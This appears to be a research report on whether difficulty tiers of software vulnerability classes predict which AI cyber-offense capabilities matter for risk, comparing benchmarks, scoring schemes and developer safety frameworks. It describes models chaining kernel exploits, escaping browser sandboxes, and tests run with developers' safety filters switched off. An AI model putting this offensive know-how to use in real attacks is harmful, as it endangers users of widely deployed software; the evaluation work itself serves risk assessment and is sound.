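# Whether vulnerability-class difficulty tiers predict which AI cyber capabilities matter for risk

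## Vulnerability classes, exploits and what a difficulty tier is

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone read data they should not see, change things they should not change, or stop a system from working. AI developers, companies and universities now test how well AI models find and use such flaws, and they often describe the results with a ranking of difficulty. Missing permission checks rank near the bottom, while memory errors in web browsers and operating-system kernels rank near the top. Success at the bottom might warn of success at the top, and success at the top might mark the point where the danger becomes serious. Whether the evidence supports either reading depends a lot on what people mean by "difficult", and their definitions differ.

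### From flaw to attack

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from such a weakness, that an attacker can use to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE identifier refers to one flaw in one product. A vulnerability class is a group of flaws with the same root cause, usually defined by a CWE entry. The boundaries between classes are not sharp, because the list is a hierarchy. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* notes that an analyst may file an overflow in the heap (the pool of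 memory a program draws on as it runs) under its own number or under the broader "out-of-bounds write".

An exploit is a working method that turns a vulnerability into a breach, and some vulnerabilities never get one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A specially made video causes the program to write a few bytes outside the memory it should use, which crashes it. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a functioning exploit from this flaw. A crash can still take a service offline, but it doesn't give the attacker access.

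Turning a crash into a breach often requires getting past a mitigation, a built-in defence that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models with several mitigations switched on and off. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory each time it runs, so an attacker cannot know an address in advance. A stack canary is a secret value stored near the address a function will return to. An overflow that reaches the address also overwrites the canary, and the program halts. A sandbox confines part of a system, so an attacker who controls that part does not yet control the rest. None of these defences protects a web page that fails to ask for a password.

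Difficulty also depends on what the attacker already knows. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. An N-day already has a public fix, which some users have not installed. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days and consider them in some ways more dangerous, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Test designers use the same distinction to set difficulty. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes tests that give the model only the vulnerable code, and easier ones that add a description of the flaw or the fix. Supplying the fix for a browser flaw therefore makes the task quite different, although the CWE number stays the same.

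### Four families of flaw

Access-control flaws are failures to check who a user is (authentication) or what that user may do (authorisation). An attacker who exploits one can do anything the unguarded function allows. MITRE's *CWE-306*, the entry on missing authentication, lists consequences ranging from reading sensitive data to running arbitrary code. It cites a 2021 case in which a researcher found 86 cloud storage containers of US municipal data open to anyone, holding 1.6 million files that included tax documents and pictures of driving licences. People call these flaws easy because the attacker sends an ordinary request and the software does its normal job. The attacker doesn't have to guess a memory layout, and a request that works once usually works again.

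Injection flaws let input run as a command, a query or code. In MITRE's standard example, a program inserts a user's text into a database query without catching the dangerous characters, and the database runs all of it. The attacker may gain the contents of the database or, where the input reaches the operating system's command line, run commands on the server. Unsafe deserialization belongs here because it can have the same result, though MITRE files it under resource control. In that case a program rebuilds objects from a stream of bytes, and a malicious stream can make it run the attacker's code. The family counts as easy because the attacker writes in a language that the receiving software already interprets, though filters can make individual cases laborious.

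Memory corruption means reading or writing memory that a program should not touch. It is possible mainly in languages such as C and C++, which leave the programmer to track where each piece of data ends and when the program has finished with it. In an ordinary program, the attacker may get a crash, a leaked secret or, at best, the ability to run code with the program's privileges. Getting from a crash to running code is difficult. An overflow of a few bytes damages whatever lies next to it, and the attacker has to find out what that is and control it, usually despite mitigations. Scrutiny adds to the difficulty, since Carlini and colleagues note that almost all the trivial flaws are gone from code that experts constantly audit.

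Memory flaws in browsers and kernels have the same root causes as those in other software, but they are much harder to exploit. A browser flaw is valuable because browsers run code supplied by web pages, so the victim only has to visit a page. But an attacker who controls the browser's script engine is normally still inside a sandbox and needs further flaws to get out. Kernel privilege escalation turns limited access to a machine into full control of it, so the attacker usually has to be on the machine already. Wang and colleagues write that kernel work is hard because all processes share the kernel's heap, which makes its layout noisy; many flaws depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control; small changes of version or configuration can alter the kernel's behaviour; and a crash provides little information. Browsers add a compiler that generates machine code while the page runs.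 It is not settled whether browsers or kernels are harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues judge browsers to be meaningfully harder, but both of the strongest models tested by Wang and colleagues succeeded less often on kernel tasks than on browser-engine tasks. However, the main runs in that test switched off the engine's sandbox, which is much of what makes a browser hard to exploit.

### A missing login check beside a use-after-free

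Suppose a company's web application has an administrative page for creating accounts. The developers hid the link from ordinary users but put no login check on the page itself. Knowing about this flaw is almost enough to exploit it, because an outsider who has the address can send one request and the application will create an administrator account for them.

In a use-after-free, a program releases a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it and uses that pointer later. According to MITRE, another part of the program may have received the same memory in the meantime, in which case the old pointer refers to somewhere inside the new data. To trigger the flaw, the attacker needs input that makes the release and the later use happen in the right order. This alone tends to produce a crash. To get further, the attacker has to influence what occupies the block when the program uses the stale pointer.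 If that works, the attacker gains an exploit primitive, a controlled partial ability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen place.

An attacker usually needs more than one primitive. Carlini and colleagues explain that when the kernel's version of ASLR is on, an attacker who can write anywhere in memory still does not know what they are overwriting, so they need another flaw that lets them read memory and locate their target. They report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities into a working exploit of the Linux kernel. In a browser, the attacker must also escape the sandbox. Any step can fail, and a failure often crashes the program and forces the attacker to start again.

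The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual severity score for vulnerabilities, reflects the same view of what makes an attack hard. Its latest version measures attack complexity by the engineering required to get past defences. Security Blue Team's *Cracking the Code* explains the reasoning: evading ASLR takes far more engineering than repeating an attack until the timing is right, but the older version penalised both equally.

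The order of difficulty can reverse when the task is finding a flaw rather than using it. Testers of C programs have tools called sanitizers, which stop a program as soon as it touches memory it has already released, so a person or a model gets a clear signal. A page without a login check loads normally and gives no such signal. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues write, automatic searches for logic flaws (gaps between what code does and what its security rules require) have historically been much more challenging than searches for memory corruption. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploit for missing authentication as high and the effectiveness of automated static analysis at detecting it as limited. AI agents have the same difficulty. In *ReproBench* (2026), a test in which agents had to reproduce known flaws in device firmware, agents could search the code for a risky copying function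 but not for a missing check. To confirm an authentication bypass, they also had to compare how the device responded to a logged-in user and to a stranger, whereas an overflow would have crashed it.

Individual flaws can also differ greatly in difficulty from others in their class. After the first prompt, Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old overflow in the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system without human help. The flaw's class and target would place it near the top of any difficulty ranking, but Carlini and colleagues call the exploit relatively straightforward because the compiler had put no canary on the vulnerable code and FreeBSD does not randomise where its kernel loads.

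### Three meanings of "tier"

A difficulty tier can rank the class of flaw, the target, or the stage of exploitation. A class tier ranks a missing login check below a use-after-free. A target tier ranks the software under attack. The scale in Brumley's *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs from toy programs through competition puzzles and ordinary open-source software to hardened systems. A stage tier ranks how far the attacker has got with a given flaw. Brumley treats target and stage as independent axes because crashing a difficult program and achieving full code execution in a toy one are different accomplishments.

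Lee and Brumley (2026) define the most detailed stage tiers in *ExploitBench*. Their five stages are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, building primitives inside the sandbox of a browser's script engine, building primitives that work outside it, and taking control of what the program executes. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses the same stages and separately counts the runs that reach the top two, because several public models had stalled just below them. Yan's version continues past the exploit to the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. Lee and Brumley number their stages from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the reverse of the ladder that Anthropic uses to grade crashes in its own tests.

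The three kinds of tier are easy to confuse because they tend to rise together. A test on access-control flaws typically uses a web application and requires only one forbidden action for success. A test on browser memory corruption uses one of the most heavily defended programs and may require full code execution. A model that passes the web test and fails the browser test has faced a harder class, a harder target and a later stage at once, so the two scores don't show which of them stopped it.

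Lee and Brumley come closer to isolating the effect of class, because all 41 of their flaws are in one target, V8, the Chrome browser's script engine. Class mattered a great deal for the public models they tested in May 2026. Several models got a primitive from flaws in the part of the engine that runs a compact format called WebAssembly, but none got one from flaws in the optimising compiler. For Mythos Preview, then unreleased, class largely no longer predicted success. The evidence for this is thin, since only three of the model's 18 complete exploits used compiler flaws. If the finding holds up, a class tier depends partly on the generation of models tested and may not apply to later ones.

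### What the tiers might predict

The order of the tiers may not match what is hard for AI models, because the rankings grew out of human experience and older tools, and models have different strengths. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does, which removes part of the old obstacle to finding logic flaws. They also expect defences that work mainly by making exploitation tedious to weaken, because a model run at scale gets through tedious steps quickly. Some of what human experts call difficult is only tedious or expensive for people, and there is no reason to expect that part of the ranking to hold for models.

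Success on a low tier does not necessarily predict success on a high one. With stage tiers, an attacker must reach faulty code before using it to hijack a program, so the probability of success at the low stage given success at the high one is close to 1. But a forecaster needs the probability of success at the high stage given success at the low one, which is not necessarily large. With class tiers, even success on the high tier doesn't imply success on the low one, since a model could write browser exploits without ever having bypassed a login.

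Forecasting can mean two things here. It can concern the ranking of models: do the models that do better on the low tier also do better on the high one? That requires a low tier on which models still differ. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the US defence contractor, gave models an easy test with a planted flaw in a small program and a hard test with a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large library. American and Chinese models alike scored near the ceiling on the planted flaw, the company writes, and nine leading models then scored zero on the real one. When everyone passes, the easy test cannot rank anybody. (The result is a little murky. The company's own table gives eight of its 18 models a score of zero for vulnerability research as a whole, which is hard to square with near-universal success on the easy half.)

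Forecasting can also mean estimating how long after models reach the low tier they will reach the high tier. The usefulness of the low tier as a warning depends on that delay, not just on how well it ranks models. Even a poor ranking could give good warning if the high tier reliably followed a year later, while a perfect one would be useless for this purpose if the delay was a few weeks. The delay can be short. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and by 7 April it was reporting Mythos Preview's browser and kernel exploits. On the V8 flaws, Anthropic found that every model it tested could reach or trigger the flaw, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress with primitives inside the engine's sandbox. Anthropic calls escaping that sandbox the next "capability cliff", and only Mythos Preview could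 do it reliably.

One argument that high tiers matter more for harm is that their exploits sell for more. Brumley treats what someone would pay for an exploit as an intuitive measure of its value, and cites rewards of $10,000 to $100,000 for exploits that escape the V8 sandbox, with black-market prices in the millions. But price reflects scarcity as well as usefulness, and a thief who wants the records behind an unguarded page has no reason to buy a browser exploit. Attackers can choose which flaw to exploit, and so can models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 took control of 210 targets, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it had been given. The classes that attackers favour also differ from those that researchers most often report. Missing authentication ranks 21st in MITRE's general list of dangerous weaknesses but 4th among flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)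 catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps. Even the KEV ranking counts flaws rather than the damage they cause, and a single flaw may give access to ten thousand company servers or to one journalist's phone.

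## How AI evaluations choose and weight vulnerability classes

A model's score on a hacking test depends on which flaws the designers included and how much each one counts. None of the main test suites samples vulnerability classes in proportion to how often attackers use them. Designers mostly take flaws from reusable sources, such as competition puzzles, bug-bounty reports or the output of automatic crash-finding tools, so the mix of classes depends on the source.

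### What the suites contain

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams attack deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The tasks cover web security and exploitation but also cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics and a miscellaneous category, so a Cybench score partly measures skills that have little to do with any vulnerability class. One task is a web application with a login protected by one-time passwords. Its source code reveals the username and password, and a type-checking mistake lets the attacker skip the one-time password. This is an access-control flaw, but the program has only a few files and was written as a puzzle.

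The flaws in the next two suites come from real software. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications, all published within about six weeks in 2024 and all with a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as logging in as administrator, reading a protected database table or making the site unresponsive, so it can pass by using a flaw other than the one the designers had in mind. In one run, an agent was given a description of an injection flaw in a payroll system but logged in as administrator through an easier injection flaw in the login form. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later version of CVE-Bench replaced file upload with remote code execution as a criterion, so scores from different versions don't measure quite the same thing.

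*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, selected from those for which a bug-bounty programme had paid the person who reported them. It classes 14 of them as "broken access control", a category from the security non-profit OWASP's list of top web risks. The category covers much more than missing permission checks. Of the 13 flaws the paper itemises under it, five are path traversals, in which a crafted file name reaches files outside the intended folder, and only three have CWE numbers that describe a failed check on the user. "Access control" results from different suites may therefore cover different flaws.

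The larger suites consist mostly of memory-corruption flaws. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. Yan explains that these are memory-safety flaws in C and C++ because the suite draws on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that feeds open-source programs malformed input until they crash. An agent succeeds if its input crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Wang and colleagues took most of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym from CyberGym and added flaws in V8 and the Linux kernel, for 898 tasks in all. Their much stricter rule requires the agent to run code it should not be able to run and use it to read a protected flag, and an AI judge must confirm that the agent used the flaw it was given. This last condition excludes 90 takeovers that GPT-5.5 achieved through other flaws, all of which CVE-Bench's rule would have counted.

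The difference in size has a lot to do with how much work it takes to build a task, and the flaws that are easiest to exploit take more work to test than memory flaws. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 person-hours to set up and exploit each web flaw. Memory flaws are already available in large numbers. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025, and a sanitizer can judge an agent's attempt without human help. Sanitizers don't detect missing permission checks. To test one BountyBench flaw, which lets a user of an AI developer platform called Lunary delete another user's project, Zhang and colleagues had to write a patched version and require that the agent's exploit work on the original and fail on the patch.

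*FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, leaves the choice of vulnerability class to the model. Irregular sets up real phones, routers, databases and hosted services with their normal defences, fixes a goal and a starting position, and doesn't say where to look. One challenge starts from access to a phone's browser and ends when the model has read the contacts. Another asks for a spreadsheet file that causes an out-of-bounds read when a program parses it. Most challenges have no planted flaw or known route, though some use old versions with known flaws, which Irregular marks separately. Irregular therefore learns the classes from the results. The drawback is that the test changes over time. A flaw that one model discovers becomes an N-day once it is public, and Irregular warns against comparing a June run with a September run, even on the same challenges.

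Booz Allen's index combines vulnerability tests with network attack tests. In the vulnerability tests, models must find the planted and genuine flaws described earlier without source code. The attack tests place the model against a Windows company network, with and without stolen credentials, and score how many of seven stages it completes, from scanning the network to controlling it as an administrator. Booz Allen describes its two flaws by the size of the program and by who put them there, and their class doesn't affect the score.

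| Suite | Size | Classes | Target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 tasks | Web flaws and exploitation, plus cryptography, forensics and other skills | Competition puzzles | Submitting the flag |
| CVE-Bench | 40 flaws | Access-control, injection and other web flaws of critical severity | Open-source web applications | Any one of eight harmful outcomes |
| BountyBench | 40 flaws | Path traversal, unsafe deserialization, denial of service, missing checks and others | 25 open-source systems | An exploit that works on the vulnerable version and fails on a patched one |
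| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | Memory corruption | 188 open-source projects | A crash in the vulnerable version only |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Memory corruption and some kernel timing flaws | Ordinary programs (520), V8 (185), Linux kernel (193) | Running unauthorised code through the given flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | Memory corruption | V8 with its normal defences on | Up to 16 separate abilities |
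| FrontierCyber | A growing suite | Whatever the model finds | Real phones, routers, databases and services | A fixed goal, with credit for partial progress |
| Cyber Weapon Index | Two programs and a network attack | Not part of the design | Compiled software and a Windows network | Finding the flaw; stages reached in the attack |

### One task, one point

The headline score is usually the share of tasks solved. This gives each task the same weight, so the vulnerability class with the most tasks counts most toward the score.

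Suppose a suite has 70 injection flaws, 20 missing permission checks and 10 browser memory flaws. Model A solves 63 of the injection tasks, 18 of the permission tasks and no browser tasks, and scores 81 out of 100. Model B solves 42, 12 and all 10, and scores 64. Model A looks well ahead, although only B can attack a browser. If each class counted for a third of the score, A would score 60 and B about 73. But each browser task would then count seven times as much as an injection task, so a little luck on the ten browser tasks could change the total a lot.

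Ordinary programs make up 58% of the tasks in ExploitGym. In the main runs, Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 157 to 120 overall, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 on the kernel tasks. The overall ranking would therefore mislead someone concerned mainly with kernel exploits.

### Human time and bounty money

Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the first team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Every task counts equally in the score, but the times show how difficult a task a model can solve. Without hints, none of the eight models tested, all from 2024, solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, and most attempts at quicker tasks succeeded. This is some of the better evidence that human difficulty can predict AI difficulty, although those models are now far behind the frontier.

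Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* lists several reasons to distrust solve times. Teams choose which puzzle to attempt first, partly by how many points it is worth. They sleep at different hours and spend some of the time waiting for computations to finish. Competitions also attract teams of different skill, so the same solve time can reflect different levels of difficulty. These problems matter little when times differ by a factor of hundreds, but they make finer comparisons unreliable.

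BountyBench weights flaws by the money awarded for them, which ranges from $40 to $30,485 for reporting a flaw and from $10 to about $7,600 for fixing one. Zhang and colleagues add up the awards for the flaws an agent finds or fixes. They put no dollar value on exploiting a flaw that someone has already described, because no programme pays separately for that, so the dollar totals leave out the part of the test closest to an attack.

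With dollar weighting, a few tasks can dominate the total, which is the opposite of the problem with equal weighting. The largest award for reporting a flaw is more than 760 times the smallest. The best agent at finding flaws found 12.5% of them, and its finds were worth $3,720 in total, about an eighth of the largest award. Awards also reflect the sponsor's budget and how much the sponsor has to lose, which are at least related to harm, unlike solve times. But a bounty is what the defender pays to learn about a flaw, and a criminal could make much more from exploiting it, or nothing at all.

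### SOLVE and its extension

Irregular's scoring system, SOLVE, replaces the competition with a structured judgement. An assessor who knows the solution gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and build the exploit, and for how much specialist knowledge the task needs. The total is a "smooth maximum", which stays close to the highest score, so a task with a simple flaw and a very difficult exploit is rated as difficult. Irregular calls totals below 4 easy, below 7 medium, below 9 hard and the rest expert.

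SOLVE rates the difficulty of individual challenges rather than ranking vulnerability classes. It counts how many classes a challenge involves, but a straightforward buffer overflow and a straightforward shell injection both rate as simple, while a subtle gap in a filter against shell injection rates as complicated. The same overflow becomes harder if the program has a stack canary or if the attacker ends up with a low-privilege account. Irregular refuses to score a CVE on its own because it has no difficulty to measure without a target and a goal. If this is right, a class's difficulty tier at best summarizes the tasks that happen to involve that class.

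Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 puzzles from a 2023 Australian competition with more than 2,000 registered teams. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each puzzle (on a logarithmic scale) and about 72% of the variation in first solve time. This is a respectable fit, given that the number of solvers and the first solve time explained only 88% of each other's variation. However, the sample is small, and Irregular chose the puzzles itself. The puzzle authors' own four labels, from beginner to hard, also matched SOLVE closely, so the extra effort of scoring with SOLVE may help explain a puzzle's difficulty more than it improves accuracy.

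The check provides no evidence about AI, and Irregular concedes that difficulty may differ between people and models. The published version of SOLVE covers only challenges where the solver can read the code, and it can't score a search for an unknown flaw because the assessor has to know the answer. For FrontierCyber, Irregular therefore predicts difficulty from properties of the target, such as the programming language, how closely experts have examined the code and how strong the mitigations are. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then checks the predictions against models' actual results. Even a correct label can go out of date, because a route that once needed elite skill can become routine when someone publishes a tool for it.

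A whole attack takes more than finding and exploiting flaws, so Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* also scores reconnaissance, stealth, deceiving people, and planning. Each step's score is the natural logarithm of the summed exponentials of its ability scores, corrected so that abilities scored at zero add nothing. The hardest ability sets the score and the others raise it slightly. An exploit rated 3.0 that requires stealth rated 1.9 gives ln(e^3.0 + e^1.9 − 1), or about 3.2, and two abilities both rated 3.0 give about 3.7. The same formula combines the steps into a score for the operation, to which planning can add up to two points.

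Irregular scored a published imitation of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, both as a whole and step by step. The whole operation scored 5.4, in the medium band. Its hardest step, moving to a second computer with stolen credentials, scored 3.4. Every step was therefore easy on Irregular's scale, and the difficulty came from combining them. A suite of isolated tasks would have made the whole operation look feasible for a newcomer.

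### Credit for getting part of the way

Cybench gives partial credit for subtasks. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this shows how far a model got. In the one-time-password puzzle, the agent answers questions such as which file contains the credentials, and can earn four points out of five without completing every step. The questions also act as hints, so Zhang and colleagues report the guided and unguided results separately.

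ExploitBench has the finest scale. Lee and Brumley divide their five stages into 16 abilities and use a program to verify each one. For example, the program places a random number in memory and checks that the agent's exploit can read it. They report which abilities a model showed, and the order of the abilities matters more than the number shown. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* lists nine of the 16 at or below the stage of building primitives inside V8's sandbox, and only two at the top stage. On a raw count, a model that never left the sandbox could score 9 out of 16 and appear more than halfway to controlling the program, even though the most heavily defended part was still ahead.

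Averaging scores for different kinds of progress also hides differences that a government would want to know about when deciding which model to worry about. In Booz Allen's September 2026 results, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both scored 38 overall. Muse Spark scored 20 for vulnerability research and 56 for the network attack, while Kimi K3 scored 38 for each. Kimi K3 was clearly better at finding flaws, but it stopped one stage short of taking control of the network, which Muse Spark did on at least some attempts.

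The index may measure permission as well as ability. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated on 28 October to cover 30 models, marks those that refused to carry out attacks without special authorisation from their developers. Some of these models still helped find flaws in compiled software. Their low attack scores usefully show what an ordinary customer can get from them, but an attacker who stole a model or removed its restraints might get much more.

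### What the safety frameworks count as dangerous

AI developers publish safety frameworks that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions do not mention vulnerability classes, and they differ on whether hardness matters. Developers revise them often, so the wording below may have changed since.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". This threshold depends mainly on scale. Because the vulnerabilities must be operationally relevant, a missing login check in software that thousands of companies use could qualify, but a hard-to-exploit flaw in software that nobody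 runs would not. The upper level, "Critical", depends on how well defended the targets are. A model reaches it by developing working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 bases its cyber threshold on consequences, specifically whether a model gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm. Any vulnerability class could meet that threshold if it caused enough damage, but evaluators have to work out which test results imply such damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, with examples including "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains", which concerns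 difficulty, and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect, which concern complete operations.

A browser-exploit test is therefore directly relevant to OpenAI's upper level and to one of Anthropic's examples. It is much less relevant to OpenAI's lower level or Google DeepMind's threshold. To assess those, an evaluator would want to know how many ordinary targets a model can break into, at what cost, and whether it can complete the attack.

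Government testing is harder to inspect. Zhang and colleagues note in BountyBench that Cybench was the only open-source cyber benchmark in the joint pre-release tests by the US and UK AI safety institutes, so competition puzzles like Cybench's had some official standing by 2025. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. There may be good reasons to classify the process, but outsiders won't be able to check which vulnerability classes it covers or how it weights them.

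### Are hard tiers a good warning sign?

Few people can write a working exploit for a modern browser or kernel, which helps protect the users of that software. Wang and colleagues note that exploitation has stayed difficult for human researchers despite decades of work. If a model can write these exploits on request, the number of people able to attack such systems could rise suddenly. V8 runs in Chrome, Edge and other software on billions of devices, so one working exploit can threaten users almost everywhere, whereas an unprotected page in one company's application usually exposes only that company.

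One reason to keep tiers based on human difficulty, even if they predict AI performance badly, is that a model adds most to what attackers could do before on tasks that are hard for people but easy for the model. Tiers based on difficulty for models would not identify those tasks.

Hard tests are also useful because they still separate the best models when easier ones no longer do. Constantin reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater's firm sells AI attack testing, so his claim warrants some skepticism, but Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* also reports that recent models had mostly saturated its single-task tests, "even those rated as hard". At that point no model had solved any of Irregular's multi-step scenarios, which suggests that the difficulty of a single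 task and the length of an operation are separate obstacles.

The case against hard tiers starts with attackers' motives. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are significantly simpler than most competition challenges because criminals want easy money and do no more work than they must. Flaws that are years old still let them run code on victims' servers, so they have little reason to find new ones. Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of zero-days by September 2026. Irregular's scoring of the APT29 imitation provides similar evidence about a state intelligence service, although an imitation built from published techniques omits any that the group has kept secret.

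In Booz Allen's September results, seven of the eight models that scored zero for vulnerability research still got into the test network. An evaluator who waited for success on the hard flaw would have had no warning about them. Sanabria suspects that the network had no security controls or active defenders. Booz Allen calls it "defended" and used intrusion-detection sensors to verify the results, but sensors that only record an attack don't stop it. The seven models might have done worse against a company with active defenders.

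A hard tier can therefore warn of danger too late. If the main danger is that models make ordinary attacks easier and more numerous, the damage could begin while models still score zero on every browser test. A test of easy flaws would not help if the main danger is a sudden supply of exploits for widely used software, because models will have reached the top score long before then.

The weight Sanabria's argument deserves depends on the price of zero-days. Attackers avoid them because they take extra work, and a model that produced them cheaply would remove that reason. Sanabria more or less accepts this, expecting criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can do the entire job, and criticizes the index for leaving out what each attack cost to run. A success rate on hard flaws would be a much better warning if the index reported that cost alongside it.

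## Controlled tests of memory-corruption exploits: programs, browsers and kernels

Forecasting from easy tiers to hard ones is most likely to work within memory corruption, because ordinary programs, browsers and kernels contain the same kinds of mistake and a model needs many of the same skills to exploit them. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, both published in May 2026, provide the best controlled evidence on whether it does work. On ExploitGym, the models that did well on ordinary programs mostly did well on kernels too. But the best model on programs wasn't the best on kernels, and results on programs did little to predict when kernel exploits would start to appear.

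### ExploitGym with the defences off

For each of the 898 flaws, Wang and colleagues gave the agent the source code, the compiled software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the fix. The agent had one attempt of up to two hours to build a working exploit. In the main runs, the mitigations and the AI companies' safety filters were off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what a customer can get them to do. When Wang's team switched OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and none of the remaining attempts reached exploitation.

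| Model | Programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 |

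The three models with enough successes to judge show no real drop in success rate from programs to browsers, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs. Mythos Preview's rates on the two are practically identical, and both GPT models did slightly better on V8 than on programs. Mythos Preview's success counts do fall, from 107 on programs to 38 on browsers and 12 on kernels, but the suite has almost three times as many program tasks as browser tasks.

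Kernel tasks are still harder than program tasks, but how much harder depends on the model. Mythos Preview's success rate was 70% lower on kernel tasks than on program tasks, while GPT-5.5's was about a sixth lower. GPT-5.4 almost never succeeded on kernel tasks.

These rates are seriously confounded because the three sets may contain different shares of flaws that no one can exploit. Most of the program flaws are crashes found by automatic testing, and many, like the FFmpeg flaw, may not lead to a working exploit. The V8 flaws come partly from Google's automatic testing and partly from human reports. Models did better on the human-reported ones, probably because people tend to report flaws with a clear security impact. Some of the kernel flaws come from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits, so those flaws are exploitable. The others come from syzbot,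 an automatic crash-finder, and may not be. Wang's team doesn't have a working exploit for every task, so it can't say how many tasks are impossible.

The confound could be large enough to change which targets look harder. If 30% of the program flaws, 40% of the V8 flaws and 60% of the kernel flaws are exploitable, Mythos Preview exploited 69% of the exploitable program flaws, 51% of the V8 flaws and 10% of the kernel flaws, which would match the familiar order of difficulty. If instead 60% of the program flaws and 30% of the V8 flaws are exploitable, the figures are 34% for programs and 68% for V8, and browsers look like the easier target. Because the rates for programs and browsers are equal, the drop in the raw counts is no evidence that the two differ in difficulty, but they could still differ.

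It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. In one V8 task, the supplied input crashed only a special debugging build and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary build. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying mistake, found another way to trigger it that made the engine read past the end of an object, and built on that until it could run code. The exploit stopped working once the normal defences were back on. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. Some of the failures in the table therefore reflect a lack of persistence, and others reflect refusals, since GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

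Comparing models on the same tasks avoids the confound, because every model faced the same dead ends. GPT-5.5 solved 34% fewer program tasks and 29% fewer V8 tasks than Mythos Preview, but 83% more kernel tasks. The data therefore suggest that kernel work requires somewhat different abilities, but they are weaker evidence of how much harder it is.

### ExploitGym with the defences on

Wang and colleagues then reran every successful task with the standard mitigations enabled. Only three models had any exploits that survived.

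| Model | Programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

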